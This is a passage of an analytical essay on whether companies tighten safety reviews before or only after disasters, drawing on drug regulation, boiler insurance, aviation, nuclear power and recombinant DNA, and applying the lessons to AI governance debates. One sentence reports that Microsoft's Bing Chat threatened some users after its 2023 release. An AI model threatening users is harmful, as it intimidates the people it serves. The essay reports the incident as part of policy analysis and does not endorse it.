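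Companies with more patents and higher research spending learned more from their design faults. But Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler treated new patent applications as a sign that attention had moved away from safety. The two findings are compatible if old patents reflect what a company's engineers know, while a burst of new applications reflects what they are working on now. Patents alone could therefore be used to argue either that an AI company is cautious or that it is not.

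Speed may matter too. *Mind the time*, an article on drug recalls from 2006 to 2016, links longer response times to fewer later failures, possibly because slower companies investigate more thoroughly. A safety review that a firm designs in the first weeks after a disaster may be rushed, like a forced recall.

The recall studies show that firms can learn from failures that kill nobody, but they reveal little about how long the learning lasts. The evidence that it fades comes mainly from the drug companies and the mines, and only the mine figures show when the learning ends.

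### Whether AI companies are already drifting

Emilio Barkett and three co-authors argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026) that AI companies show four mechanisms familiar from earlier disasters. The first is production pressure, which they see in the competition between companies and between the United States and China. People who want to delay a release must now make the case against going ahead. The second is false assurance from prior success. When a model passes its tests and causes no catastrophe in use, its developers take this as evidence that the model is safe and the tests are adequate, which makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next model.

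"Structural secrecy" means that warnings fail to reach the people who decide, even though no one hides them. At AI companies, safety researchers, product teams and executives work in separate groups with different information, and several researchers have left, saying their companies put products before safety. The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and enforce the results. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf.

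The argument identifies real weaknesses, but all three of its historical cases are disasters, so they can't be used to estimate how likely those weaknesses are to lead to one. Suppose 100 companies operate under all four mechanisms and three of them have a catastrophe. Someone who studies only those three will find the mechanisms every time and miss the 97 companies that had the same problems without a catastrophe. The authors accept that their cases show how drift works, "not how often they end in failure".

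They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This makes it more plausible that AI companies are drifting too. It also makes drift less useful as a warning sign, because something so common cannot by itself explain why one firm has a disaster and another does not.

The word "deviance" is also hard to apply to AI companies, because it implies a departure from a standard. NASA had such a standard, but AI developers have few agreed ones, and Barkett and colleagues note that common practice becomes the baseline instead. A company that never had a strict review needs to create one, not restore one that has eroded. Frontier safety frameworks have changed this somewhat since 2023 by giving outsiders written commitments to compare with companies' later conduct.

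AI companies also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't prevent drift if the pressures stay the same, but they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify. The researchers' departures and the changes to safety policies could be signs of drift or of companies learning under difficult conditions.

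They suggest testing this by classifying every revision of the companies' published policies and comparing its timing with outside events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety and should strengthen or qualify the thresholds. If they are drifting, the wording should become more permissive, and changes should follow moves by competitors. Timing alone will rarely show which is happening, because rival models and new safety findings now appear so often that almost any revision will come soon after both. Researchers would also have to check what each revision newly permits and whether the company had new evidence that the risk was smaller.

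## The view that strictness can be built before a disaster

A disaster makes a firm stricter by changing what its managers expect to lose and what they pay attention to. Some people conclude that anything else with the same effects could make a firm stricter sooner. A court or an insurer can make an accident expensive for a firm that has never had one, and reports of near misses can draw attention to a danger before it kills anybody.

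Economists who study accident law have worked out this argument in the most detail, but it also has supporters in AI policy. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that those on domestic safety rules were quite optimistic about borrowing from established industries.

### Why a firm skips a review that is worth its cost

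Suppose a firm is about to release a product with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A safety review would cost $20 million and halve that chance. On average, the review would prevent $50 million of harm (0.5 per cent of $10 billion), so society would gain $30 million after paying for it. But the firm owns only $1 billion, and no court can make it pay more than that. The review would therefore save the firm an average of only $5 million (0.5 per cent of $1 billion), which is less than the review costs. So the firm skips the review, even if nobody there is careless or dishonest.

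A firm in this position is "judgment-proof". As Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), it treats any liability above its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. If it looks only at the money, it will pay for a review when

*reduction in the chance of harm × the most the firm can lose > cost of the review.*

With these numbers, the two sides are equal when the firm can lose $4 billion. A richer firm would carry out the review without any new law.

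The example so far assumes that the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts count the review as reasonable care, a firm that carries it out escapes liability, so the review saves 1 per cent of what the firm can lose instead of 0.5 per cent. That is $10 million here, still less than the review costs, but a firm with $2 billion to lose would break even.

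A firm also can't safely defend skipping a safety review by saying that its rivals skip it too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of one.

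Liability also depends on victims being able to sue and win. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* lists four considerations in choosing between liability and safety rules: the chance that a firm will escape a lawsuit, whether it can pay, whether firms or the authorities know more about the risk, and what each system costs to run. If a firm could pay the full $10 billion but had only a 40 per cent chance of being held liable, the review would save it $20 million, just enough to cover the review's cost.

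### How each mechanism changes the result

Suppose the law now forbids the release unless the firm has insurance for the full $10 billion. If the insurer charges every firm $100 million, the average loss without a review, then the review saves the firm nothing, whereas before the law it saved $5 million. Shavell warned that compulsory insurance can make firms less careful if insurers cannot tell which firms are careful.

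**Risk-priced insurance.** An insurer that can check the review will charge $100 million without it and $50 million with it, so the firm spends $20 million on the review to save $50 million in premiums. Full cover isn't necessary, since $3 billion of cover on top of the firm's own $1 billion is enough for the review to break even. But the review is hard to check. Shavell points out that an insurer can easily confirm that a safety device exists but may struggle to tell how well a company trains its operators. A review is more like training, because a hurried one and a careful one can produce the same certificate.

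Lawmakers could instead require a firm to own at least $4 billion before it releases the product. That would exclude firms that could easily afford the review and the average loss but not the worst case. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance may shut out poorer firms too.

**A duty to prove safety first.** Nuclear regulators require operators to show that certain risks stay below preset limits. Hatz calls this approach "affirmative safety". If the limit here is a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, the firm can't sell without the review, even if it has few assets. It will pay the $20 million for the review as long as the product earns enough to cover that and the remaining $5 million of expected liability.

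This duty makes the firm careful but doesn't make it pay for the remaining risk. Suppose the product's total value to society is only $60 million, and the firm collects all of it. The review costs $20 million and the remaining risk costs $50 million on average, so society expects to lose $10 million. The firm still sells the product because it expects to keep $35 million. With full risk-priced insurance, it would bear the whole $70 million and drop the product. A regulator may also set the limit in the wrong place. Shavell (1984) therefore concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

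**Rules that bind rivals equally.** A review takes time, which a competitor can use to get ahead. Suppose two firms both have full risk-priced insurance, and if only one of them reviews, it loses $40 million of profit to the other. The table gives the first firm's total cost in each case, in millions of dollars.

| | Rival reviews | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews | 70 | 110 |
| Firm skips | 60 | 100 |

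Skipping the review saves a firm $10 million whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore skip it and bear $100 million each, although each would bear only $70 million if both had to review, so they should welcome a rule that binds them both. Without the insurance requirement they would oppose the rule, because each firm would bear $25 million if both reviewed, including its remaining liability, but only $10 million if neither did. An industry is likely to ask for common rules only when accidents already cost it a lot.

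**Near-miss reporting.** All these calculations assume that the risk is known. If managers think the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent when it is 1 per cent, even a firm that would pay for all the harm values the review at only $5 million. Disasters are too rare to correct this mistake quickly, but near misses are more frequent and can reveal it sooner. If one near miss in a hundred turns into a disaster, a product with a 1 per cent risk produces about one near miss per release, and a product with a 0.1 per cent risk produces about one every ten releases. After ten releases, the firm would have seen about ten near misses instead of the one its managers expected, and the chance that it had already suffered a disaster would be only about 10 per cent.

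Better information makes less difference to the firm with $1 billion. Its estimate of the saving from a review rises from $500,000 to $5 million, but it still skips the review. Near-miss reports can correct a firm's mistaken estimate, but that doesn't make the review worth paying for if the firm couldn't pay the full damages from a disaster.

### Fuel tanks and oil wells

Michigan provides some of the best evidence on risk-priced insurance. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them petrol stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that charged every owner the same fee, whatever the condition of the tanks. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 its owners had to buy private insurance. One insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank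 more than 35 years old, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*

Leaks in Michigan fell from 6.51 to 2.56 a year per 100 sites, while those in Illinois fell from 5.23 to 2.82. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, estimate that Michigan's switch cut leaks by more than 20 per cent, preventing over 3,000 in eight years. Michigan began with a higher rate and slightly older tanks, which left more room for improvement. Its owners also had a new reason to hide leaks, because a leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 per cent. The researchers thought concealment unlikely, because it risked a fine of $11,000 a day and inspectors looked for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank.

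Texas tried something similar in 2001, when it required oil and gas companies to buy cover for damage beyond their own assets. As the arithmetic predicts, small drillers then broke the water-protection rules less often, while large drillers, which already had more to lose, barely changed (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). The small drillers with the worst records left the market, and *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

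Fines may not achieve this, because a small firm can escape them through bankruptcy, as Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* Neither state waited for a single great disaster, but thousands of tanks had already leaked, and insurers needed that experience to set prices. Insurers of a new technology may have no comparable experience.

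### Steam boilers

Insurers' inspection of steam boilers is an older and less encouraging test. Bartrip reports in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that 104 recorded explosions killed 209 people in Britain in the 1840s, and 248 killed 486 in the 1850s. In January 1855, the engineer William Fairbairn persuaded 271 steam users in Manchester to form an inspection association. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, traces the association to a public meeting after a disastrous explosion the year before. Fairbairn also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

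The association only gave advice, and at first it paid nothing if a boiler it had inspected burst. It refused to sell insurance because it thought insured owners would become careless. Other companies sold policies from 1859 and took so much of its business that it began offering a guarantee in 1864. But many owners insured a boiler for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, just to get a cheap inspection, and the insurer, with little to lose, sometimes didn't inspect it.

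By 1870 independent inspectors covered fewer than a fifth of British boilers, and probably the better-kept ones. An insurer could refuse to renew the policy on a boiler that failed inspection, but the owner could keep using it, and some did, with disastrous results. Bartrip judges that private inspection never controlled explosions because owners could refuse it. The private inspection bodies also delayed compulsory inspection by lobbying against it, and an 1882 act provided only for inquiries after explosions. Deaths fell from about 1870, but better steel and construction may explain much of the decline.

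Liability did little to help, because injured workers could seldom afford to sue and rarely won. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion".

Businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, began meeting in 1857 and developed the idea of combining boiler inspection with insurance. At the time, a boiler was exploding almost every four days, according to HSB, the company that grew out of those meetings. HSB opened in June 1866, a year after boilers exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* and killed more than 1,500 people. Even that disaster produced little interest in a full investigation, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

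The American insurers took inspection seriously, and Fitch, writing for actuaries on the Hartford company's fiftieth anniversary, put its cost at about half of all premiums. Inspectors had found nearly 1.7 million defects in ten years. About 184,000 were dangerous, and many of those would presumably have caused explosions. But the insurers inspected only boilers whose owners chose to buy cover. In 1880, fourteen years after the Hartford company opened, 170 American boilers exploded and killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*.

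Binding rules came slowly, and after deaths. *Fales & Gray Explosion Underscores Need for a Hartford Hospital* recounts that Connecticut passed a boiler inspection law ten years after an 1854 explosion in Hartford. Massachusetts appointed a board to write its boiler rules only after an explosion at a Brockton shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. Fitch also noticed that explosions of railway locomotives, most of which were uninsured, had declined since a federal commission began requiring its approval of their design, construction and inspection. In these cases, an outside body with the power to refuse approval seems to have prevented explosions that voluntary insurance could not.

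### The Air Commerce Act of 1926

When an aircraft crashed, the public tended to blame flying in general, so a careful airline could not win over nervous passengers by itself. This helps to explain why aviation leaders championed the Air Commerce Act, which required pilots to hold licences and aircraft to have certificates of airworthiness. The Commerce Department certified its first aircraft design in March 1927.

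The act came before large airliners could crash with dozens of passengers, but stunt flyers and air mail pilots had been dying for years. Bills to regulate civil flying were already before Congress when the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in September 1925, killing 14 of its crew. The row that followed led President Coolidge to appoint a board on aviation policy, which recommended that the Commerce Department take charge of civil flying. A military accident therefore helped bring about the act, along with the companies' support.

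Other governments had moved earlier. The Paris Convention of 1919 required aircraft on international flights to have a certificate of airworthiness, at a time when regular passenger services had barely begun. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Both measures fit firms' incentives, because they bound competitors equally in an industry that was already losing business because people were afraid to fly.

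### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the work after another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacteria might escape and spread. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms.

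About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, and that some experiments should wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this agreement. The guidelines required laboratories that took NIH money to submit their experiments for review, and prohibited the most dangerous experiments.

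This review came before recombinant DNA had hurt anyone, about five years after Pollack's warning. But the scientists were giving up time rather than sales, and the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who disobeyed. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although many said they would follow them. Even a funded laboratory failed to follow them once it was in a race. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to copy the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified.

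The NIH relaxed the guidelines from January 1979, about two and a half years after issuing them. By then many experiments had been done without harm, and tests suggested that weakened laboratory bacteria survived poorly outside the lab. If the danger was much smaller than Berg and others had feared, the NIH was right to loosen the rules, and this was not erosion. But people also cite a long run without accidents when a safety review is gradually weakening, so the tests are better evidence that the danger was small than the lack of accidents is.

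### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew and the air traffic controllers had understood the landing clearance differently. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach Trans World.

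The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in April 1976. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system has since received more than two million reports.

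A disaster therefore produced the system, and the earlier near miss changed the conduct of only one airline. The system also cannot stop an aircraft from flying. It corrects estimates of risk, but somebody else must act on them, which may require preparation. One work that Hatz reviews recommends deciding in advance which events a developer must report, because otherwise people will argue about each one after it happens.

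### The nuclear operators' institute

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, passed long before the Three Mile Island accident, required American nuclear operators to carry insurance but capped their liability at the maximum cover available, as Kierans and colleagues explain. The act was meant to provide quick compensation. Its effect on caution is less clear, because a cap limits what a firm can lose, just as a shortage of assets does. In the arithmetic above, a firm worth $10 billion whose liability is capped at $1 billion has no more reason to pay for the review than a firm that owns only $1 billion.

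After the accident, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant, and INPO compares the grades in front of the companies' chief executives. The operators feared that another accident anywhere might close all their plants. Since 1975, the law had also required each of them to pay a share of the bill for a serious accident at any other operator's reactor.

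INPO cannot close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, it criticised management for years with little result. In March 1987 the federal regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a severe assessment, and senior executives left in 1988. Pressure from other companies seems to have worked there only after the regulator had shut the plant down.

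### Where the views disagree about facts

Whether a safety review came before or after a disaster depends on whose accident counts. One company owned the reactor at Three Mile Island, and all the other reactor owners accepted inspections without having had such an accident. Airlines gained a reporting system after a crash at one of them. These cases support the claim that one firm's accident can make other firms stricter, which is weaker than the claim this view began with. This effect is valuable if the first accident is survivable, but doesn't help if that accident is itself the catastrophe.

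People who think lessons fade expect caution to weaken as memories do. A safety review backed by insurance should last longer, because the premium is due every year whether or not anyone remembers an accident. But insurers also compete with each other. In Fitch's time, thirteen American companies sold boiler insurance, and average rates had fallen from between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the sum insured to below 1 per cent. Fitch warned that any serious cut in inspection spending would probably increase losses by more than it saved. If reviews weaken while the premiums or legal duties behind them stay the same, fading memory cannot be the whole explanation.

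Whether a near miss can make firms stricter without a disaster depends partly on who hears about it. Information from United's narrow escape could have saved the Trans World flight if Trans World had heard about it. A fair test would be to find near misses that every firm concerned heard about, and check whether any firm then held back a product at substantial cost. Counting reports would not settle this, because a firm can file thousands without changing anything.

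Outside pressure changed the behaviour of tank owners in Michigan and drillers in Texas. But there were many of these firms, their risks were familiar, and part of the improvement came from the worst of them closing. Fitch thought that even after decades of explosions, a boiler insurer could predict the timing and cost of a catastrophe no better than those of an earthquake. Liability, insurance and the outside audits that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI would have to work in an industry with a handful of very large companies and hardly any record of serious accidents. An insurer there might have to rely on its own inspection of each firm, and the inspection would matter most if refusing cover could stop a release.

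## The view that strict gates before clear evidence cost too much

A strict gate also does harm when it holds back something good. The victims are hard to identify, because a patient who dies while a useful drug awaits approval looks like anyone else who died of the disease.

Unlike a firm's managers, who are under pressure not to wait, a regulator's staff have an incentive to delay. An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain the decision to Congress, but hardly anyone complains when an official rejects a good one. Critics of strict gates therefore expect outside reviewers to be too cautious, especially when they write the rules before anyone understands the harm.

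On this view, early rules have other faults. Regulators must guess which products are dangerous, so they may burden safe ones and miss dangerous ones. A review that costs every firm the same amount also burdens small firms most. A $20 million review costs 2 per cent of sales for a firm that sells $1 billion, but 40 per cent for one that sells $50 million. The rules also tend to stay in place, because firms that have paid to comply don't want rivals to enter more cheaply, and an official who repeals a rule will get the blame for the next accident.

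### Peltzman's study of the 1962 drug amendments

The best-known evidence is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 amendments, which required proof that a new drug worked. Peltzman used figures from before 1962 to forecast how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments, and the actual number fell far short. Drugs with a new active substance dropped from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70.

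Peltzman then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth, using the demand for new drugs that did reach the market. To test whether the amendments had at least kept out useless drugs, he looked at how sales of new drugs changed as doctors gained experience with them. If many of the earlier drugs had been useless, doctors should have stopped prescribing them, and should have done so less often with drugs introduced after 1962. He found little sign of this difference.

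Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, summarises the results. The amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug and did not reduce the share of drugs that were ineffective. They raised drug prices by $50 million a year because fewer drugs competed. The net cost was $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

A comparison of the years before and after a law can't separate the law's effects from those of everything else that changed. The thalidomide disaster might have made firms more careful even without the amendments, and chemists might have been running out of easy discoveries. A 1985 article from the Cato Institute puts the cost of developing a drug in 1976 at 10 to 20 times its level in the early 1960s. That is far more than the doubling Peltzman attributed to the amendments, so either other causes contributed or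 the agency grew stricter after his study.

### The drug lag

Comparing countries helps with this problem, because drug companies everywhere draw on the same science. By the mid-1970s critics complained of a "drug lag", meaning that new medicines reached Americans later than people elsewhere. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, had compared the United States with Britain and found that many more new drugs reached British patients first, or reached only them. American companies increasingly launched drugs abroad before trying to sell them at home.

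Economists also used the British industry as a control. New drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but fell further in the United States. Part of the American decline would therefore probably have happened without the amendments, which are a plausible cause of the rest.

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) adds a third comparison, within the United States, where doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA has never reviewed. It concludes from all three that the FDA does more harm than good. But these drugs have already passed a safety review, so the third comparison bears only on the test of effectiveness.

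A delay in approving drugs can also save lives. Almost all the children harmed by thalidomide were born in Europe, because the American agency had not approved the drug. The agency kept it off the market under the 1938 safety review, before the amendments that Peltzman studied. Thalidomide is therefore good evidence for requiring a safety review before sale, but much weaker evidence for the stricter review those amendments introduced.

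### What the missing drugs and the averted disasters were worth

Critics could accept that fewer new drugs appeared and still reject Peltzman's estimate of the cost. Reason expected the agency's defenders to deny that consumers can judge whether a drug works. The objection is serious because many patients recover whatever they take, and a useless drug can keep selling for years.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how many of the drugs were useless. The country lost about 23 effective drugs a year if a tenth of new drugs were useless both before and after 1962, but only 5 if half were useless before and none afterwards. An effective drug may also be little better than an older one, yet it has the same weight in a simple count as a breakthrough. On the other hand, people who can't get a new drug may turn to treatments that the agency doesn't review, in which case the gate does more harm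 than it appears to.

The benefit of preventing disasters is harder to measure. Peltzman estimated the benefit of preventing a "typical" disaster, such as thalidomide, through two more years of testing, but the worst disaster may be much worse than that. At a net cost of $350 million a year, the amendments would break even if they also prevented one $7 billion disaster every twenty years, but eight years of data could not show whether they did.

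A 1977 essay from the Cato Institute found no obvious way to tell whether the agency was too quick to approve drugs or too quick to reject them. Policymakers gave attempts to measure this an "exceedingly chilly reception".

### The argument applied to AI

Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" apply similar reasoning to AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several of these calls and replies to them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and wrote that the state's approach must rest on evidence and science. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep existing rules until researchers understand AI's "marginal risk", the risk it adds beyond that of other computer systems.

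Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy", and called for testing, a registry and incident reporting.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the 16, made a fuller argument with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to correct mistakes. They also think nobody can give a meaningful probability of an AI catastrophe. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents and poker players can calculate odds from a known deck, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable basis, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a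 government that restricts people because of such estimates is acting on a belief that reasonable people can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that reviewers can find a product's dangers before it is in use. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. In practice it missed two-thirds of cases, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool would have passed a gate based on those tests. But a reviewer who insisted on a hospital trial first could have found the fault, so the example is as much a reason to improve gates as to have fewer of them.

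The same problem affects rules that cover AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and these rules don't count that computation. Lawfare, a legal website, warns that the definitions in many state and federal bills may not fit future models.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor call for governments to invest in "resilience", the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, instead of licences. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals secure their computers. They argue that blocking a release would gain little time, because rivals can match the leading models within months, and that governments would need ever wider powers to enforce the block.

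Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers can use a new model at once, without the slow changes that a business must make. That weakens the argument from gradual adoption, which the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects altogether. A few extra months before release may also help, because defenders need time to repair security flaws. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. They regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could provide some of that time.

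### The charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training or releases (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and startups can't. He said that big companies can absorb the fixed costs, but the many small custom models that businesses use cannot (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

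Sacks also objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training computation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts this at about one-hundredth of the computation used to train the leading models.

Evidence from medicines supports part of the charge. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* reports that as American drug rules became stricter, new drugs came increasingly from large multinational companies. A gate can therefore help big companies even if nobody designed it to do so.

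The details of Anthropic's proposal weaken the charge. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would apply its rules to models above 10²⁵ operations only if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A startup below both limits would be exempt, however large its model. Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries to slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*).

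Much would depend on whether Congress kept the financial limits and whether a business that customises a large model would count as its developer. Exemptions also carry a risk. VandeHei and Allen point out that anyone can download some smaller models and remove most of their safeguards.

Amodei's motives can't settle the matter. A company would ask for binding rules if it wanted to shut out competitors, but also if it feared an accident and couldn't be careful unless its competitors were too. Some supporters of regulation are also wary. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks the government should regulate AI but not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

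### Why waiting may not produce the evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding proof of harm before acting can stop anyone from gathering that proof. AI companies hold much of the information and have reasons to keep it private. Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant threatened some users after its release in February 2023. Microsoft fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

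The companies also pay for much of the research. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had 17 authors, and Casper and colleagues found that five of them had business ties that the article did not disclose. A later note said that several had unlisted affiliations but gave no details. So each side can accuse some of its opponents of self-interest, which is a reason to check their evidence but doesn't refute their arguments.

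Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Not knowing enough about a danger can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is also a reason to adopt process rules that would help people learn more about it.

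They list 15 aims for such rules, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of them and the United States one.

Many people on the other side accept this. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes reducing uncertainty as arguably the main task of regulation for now. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied Anthropic's proposal, Amodei (2026) concedes that the right policies were hard to design before AI's effects were visible. Anthropic therefore began by supporting transparency laws, but now considers them insufficient.

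The argument for process rules doesn't justify a gate that can block a release. Requiring a developer to carry out a review is a process rule, but blocking the release is a substantive one. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence may be a fair reason to delay substantive rules. They also treat the extra paperwork as negligible, although it is a fixed cost of the kind Sacks complains about.

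### Whether the harm is recoverable and the gate removable

The dispute over blocking gates depends largely on whether society could recover from the worst harm, and whether a government would loosen a gate that proved unnecessary. Suppose a gate costs $1 billion a year in delayed products, and researchers need three years to learn whether a danger is real. If it is real, it will cause a disaster within those three years unless the gate is in place. The table gives the average cost of each policy in billions of dollars, excluding costs after the third year for any gate that proves necessary.

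| Chance that the danger is real | Cost of the disaster | No gate | Gate, dropped after 3 years if needless | Gate, kept for 30 years if needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 3 | 27 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 3 | 27 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 30 |

In the first and last rows, the gate is worth having only if the government will drop it when it proves needless. If the disaster could end civilisation, no sum of money seems large enough to represent the loss, so the gate looks worthwhile at almost any probability of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that calculations with infinite losses lead to absurd conclusions.

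The evidence from medicines comes from an industry where a company can withdraw a bad product. People already injured may never recover, but the withdrawal prevents further injuries. An AI developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded to their own computers. Resilience also works only if the first harm is survivable, so it is a better answer to fraud or faulty medical advice than to a system that nobody can control.

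A danger can also be foreseeable without a statistical record. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) points out that geologists expected Mount St Helens to erupt although it had been quiet for more than a century. But they had seen other volcanoes erupt, while AI researchers have no comparable experience of losing control of an advanced system.

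The evidence on whether governments remove needless gates is mixed. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after about two and a half years, and court rulings and executive action ended American restrictions on encryption software. By contrast, the effectiveness test for drugs is still in force after more than sixty years, though its supporters would say it is still needed. An agency can usually revise its own guidelines more easily than Congress can amend a law, and Congress could give a new gate an expiry date.

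But making needless gates easy to remove also makes it easy to weaken gates that are still needed. A law could guard against this by requiring test results, like those on recombinant DNA, before anyone loosened a gate for AI. Researchers would first have to agree on which tests could show that the danger was small.

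## Medicines: approval before sale

Congress required a safety review in 1938 and later added the effectiveness test whose cost Peltzman tried to measure. In 2007 it also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more power over drugs already on sale. Congress passed each of these three laws after a drug had injured or killed people.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that worked against bacterial infections. In 1937 a Tennessee company wanted a liquid version that would appeal to children, so its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison chemically related to antifreeze. The company tested the flavour but not the toxicity, which no law required it to test. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*, 105 patients died.

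The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made. Those six gallons caused all the deaths. The agency could legally seize the bottles only because the label was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. If the company had sold it as a "solution", the agency would have had no right to seize it.

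President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, only about eight months after the first reports of deaths. Congress was slower than that lag suggests, because it had been considering a drug bill since 1933. According to Ballentine (1981), *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, most of the arguments over the bill were settled by 1937. The lag would probably be longer in an industry with no such bill already under consideration.

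### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the FDA gave Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, an application to sell the sedative thalidomide under the name Kevadon. Clarke notes in *50 Years Ago* that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug.

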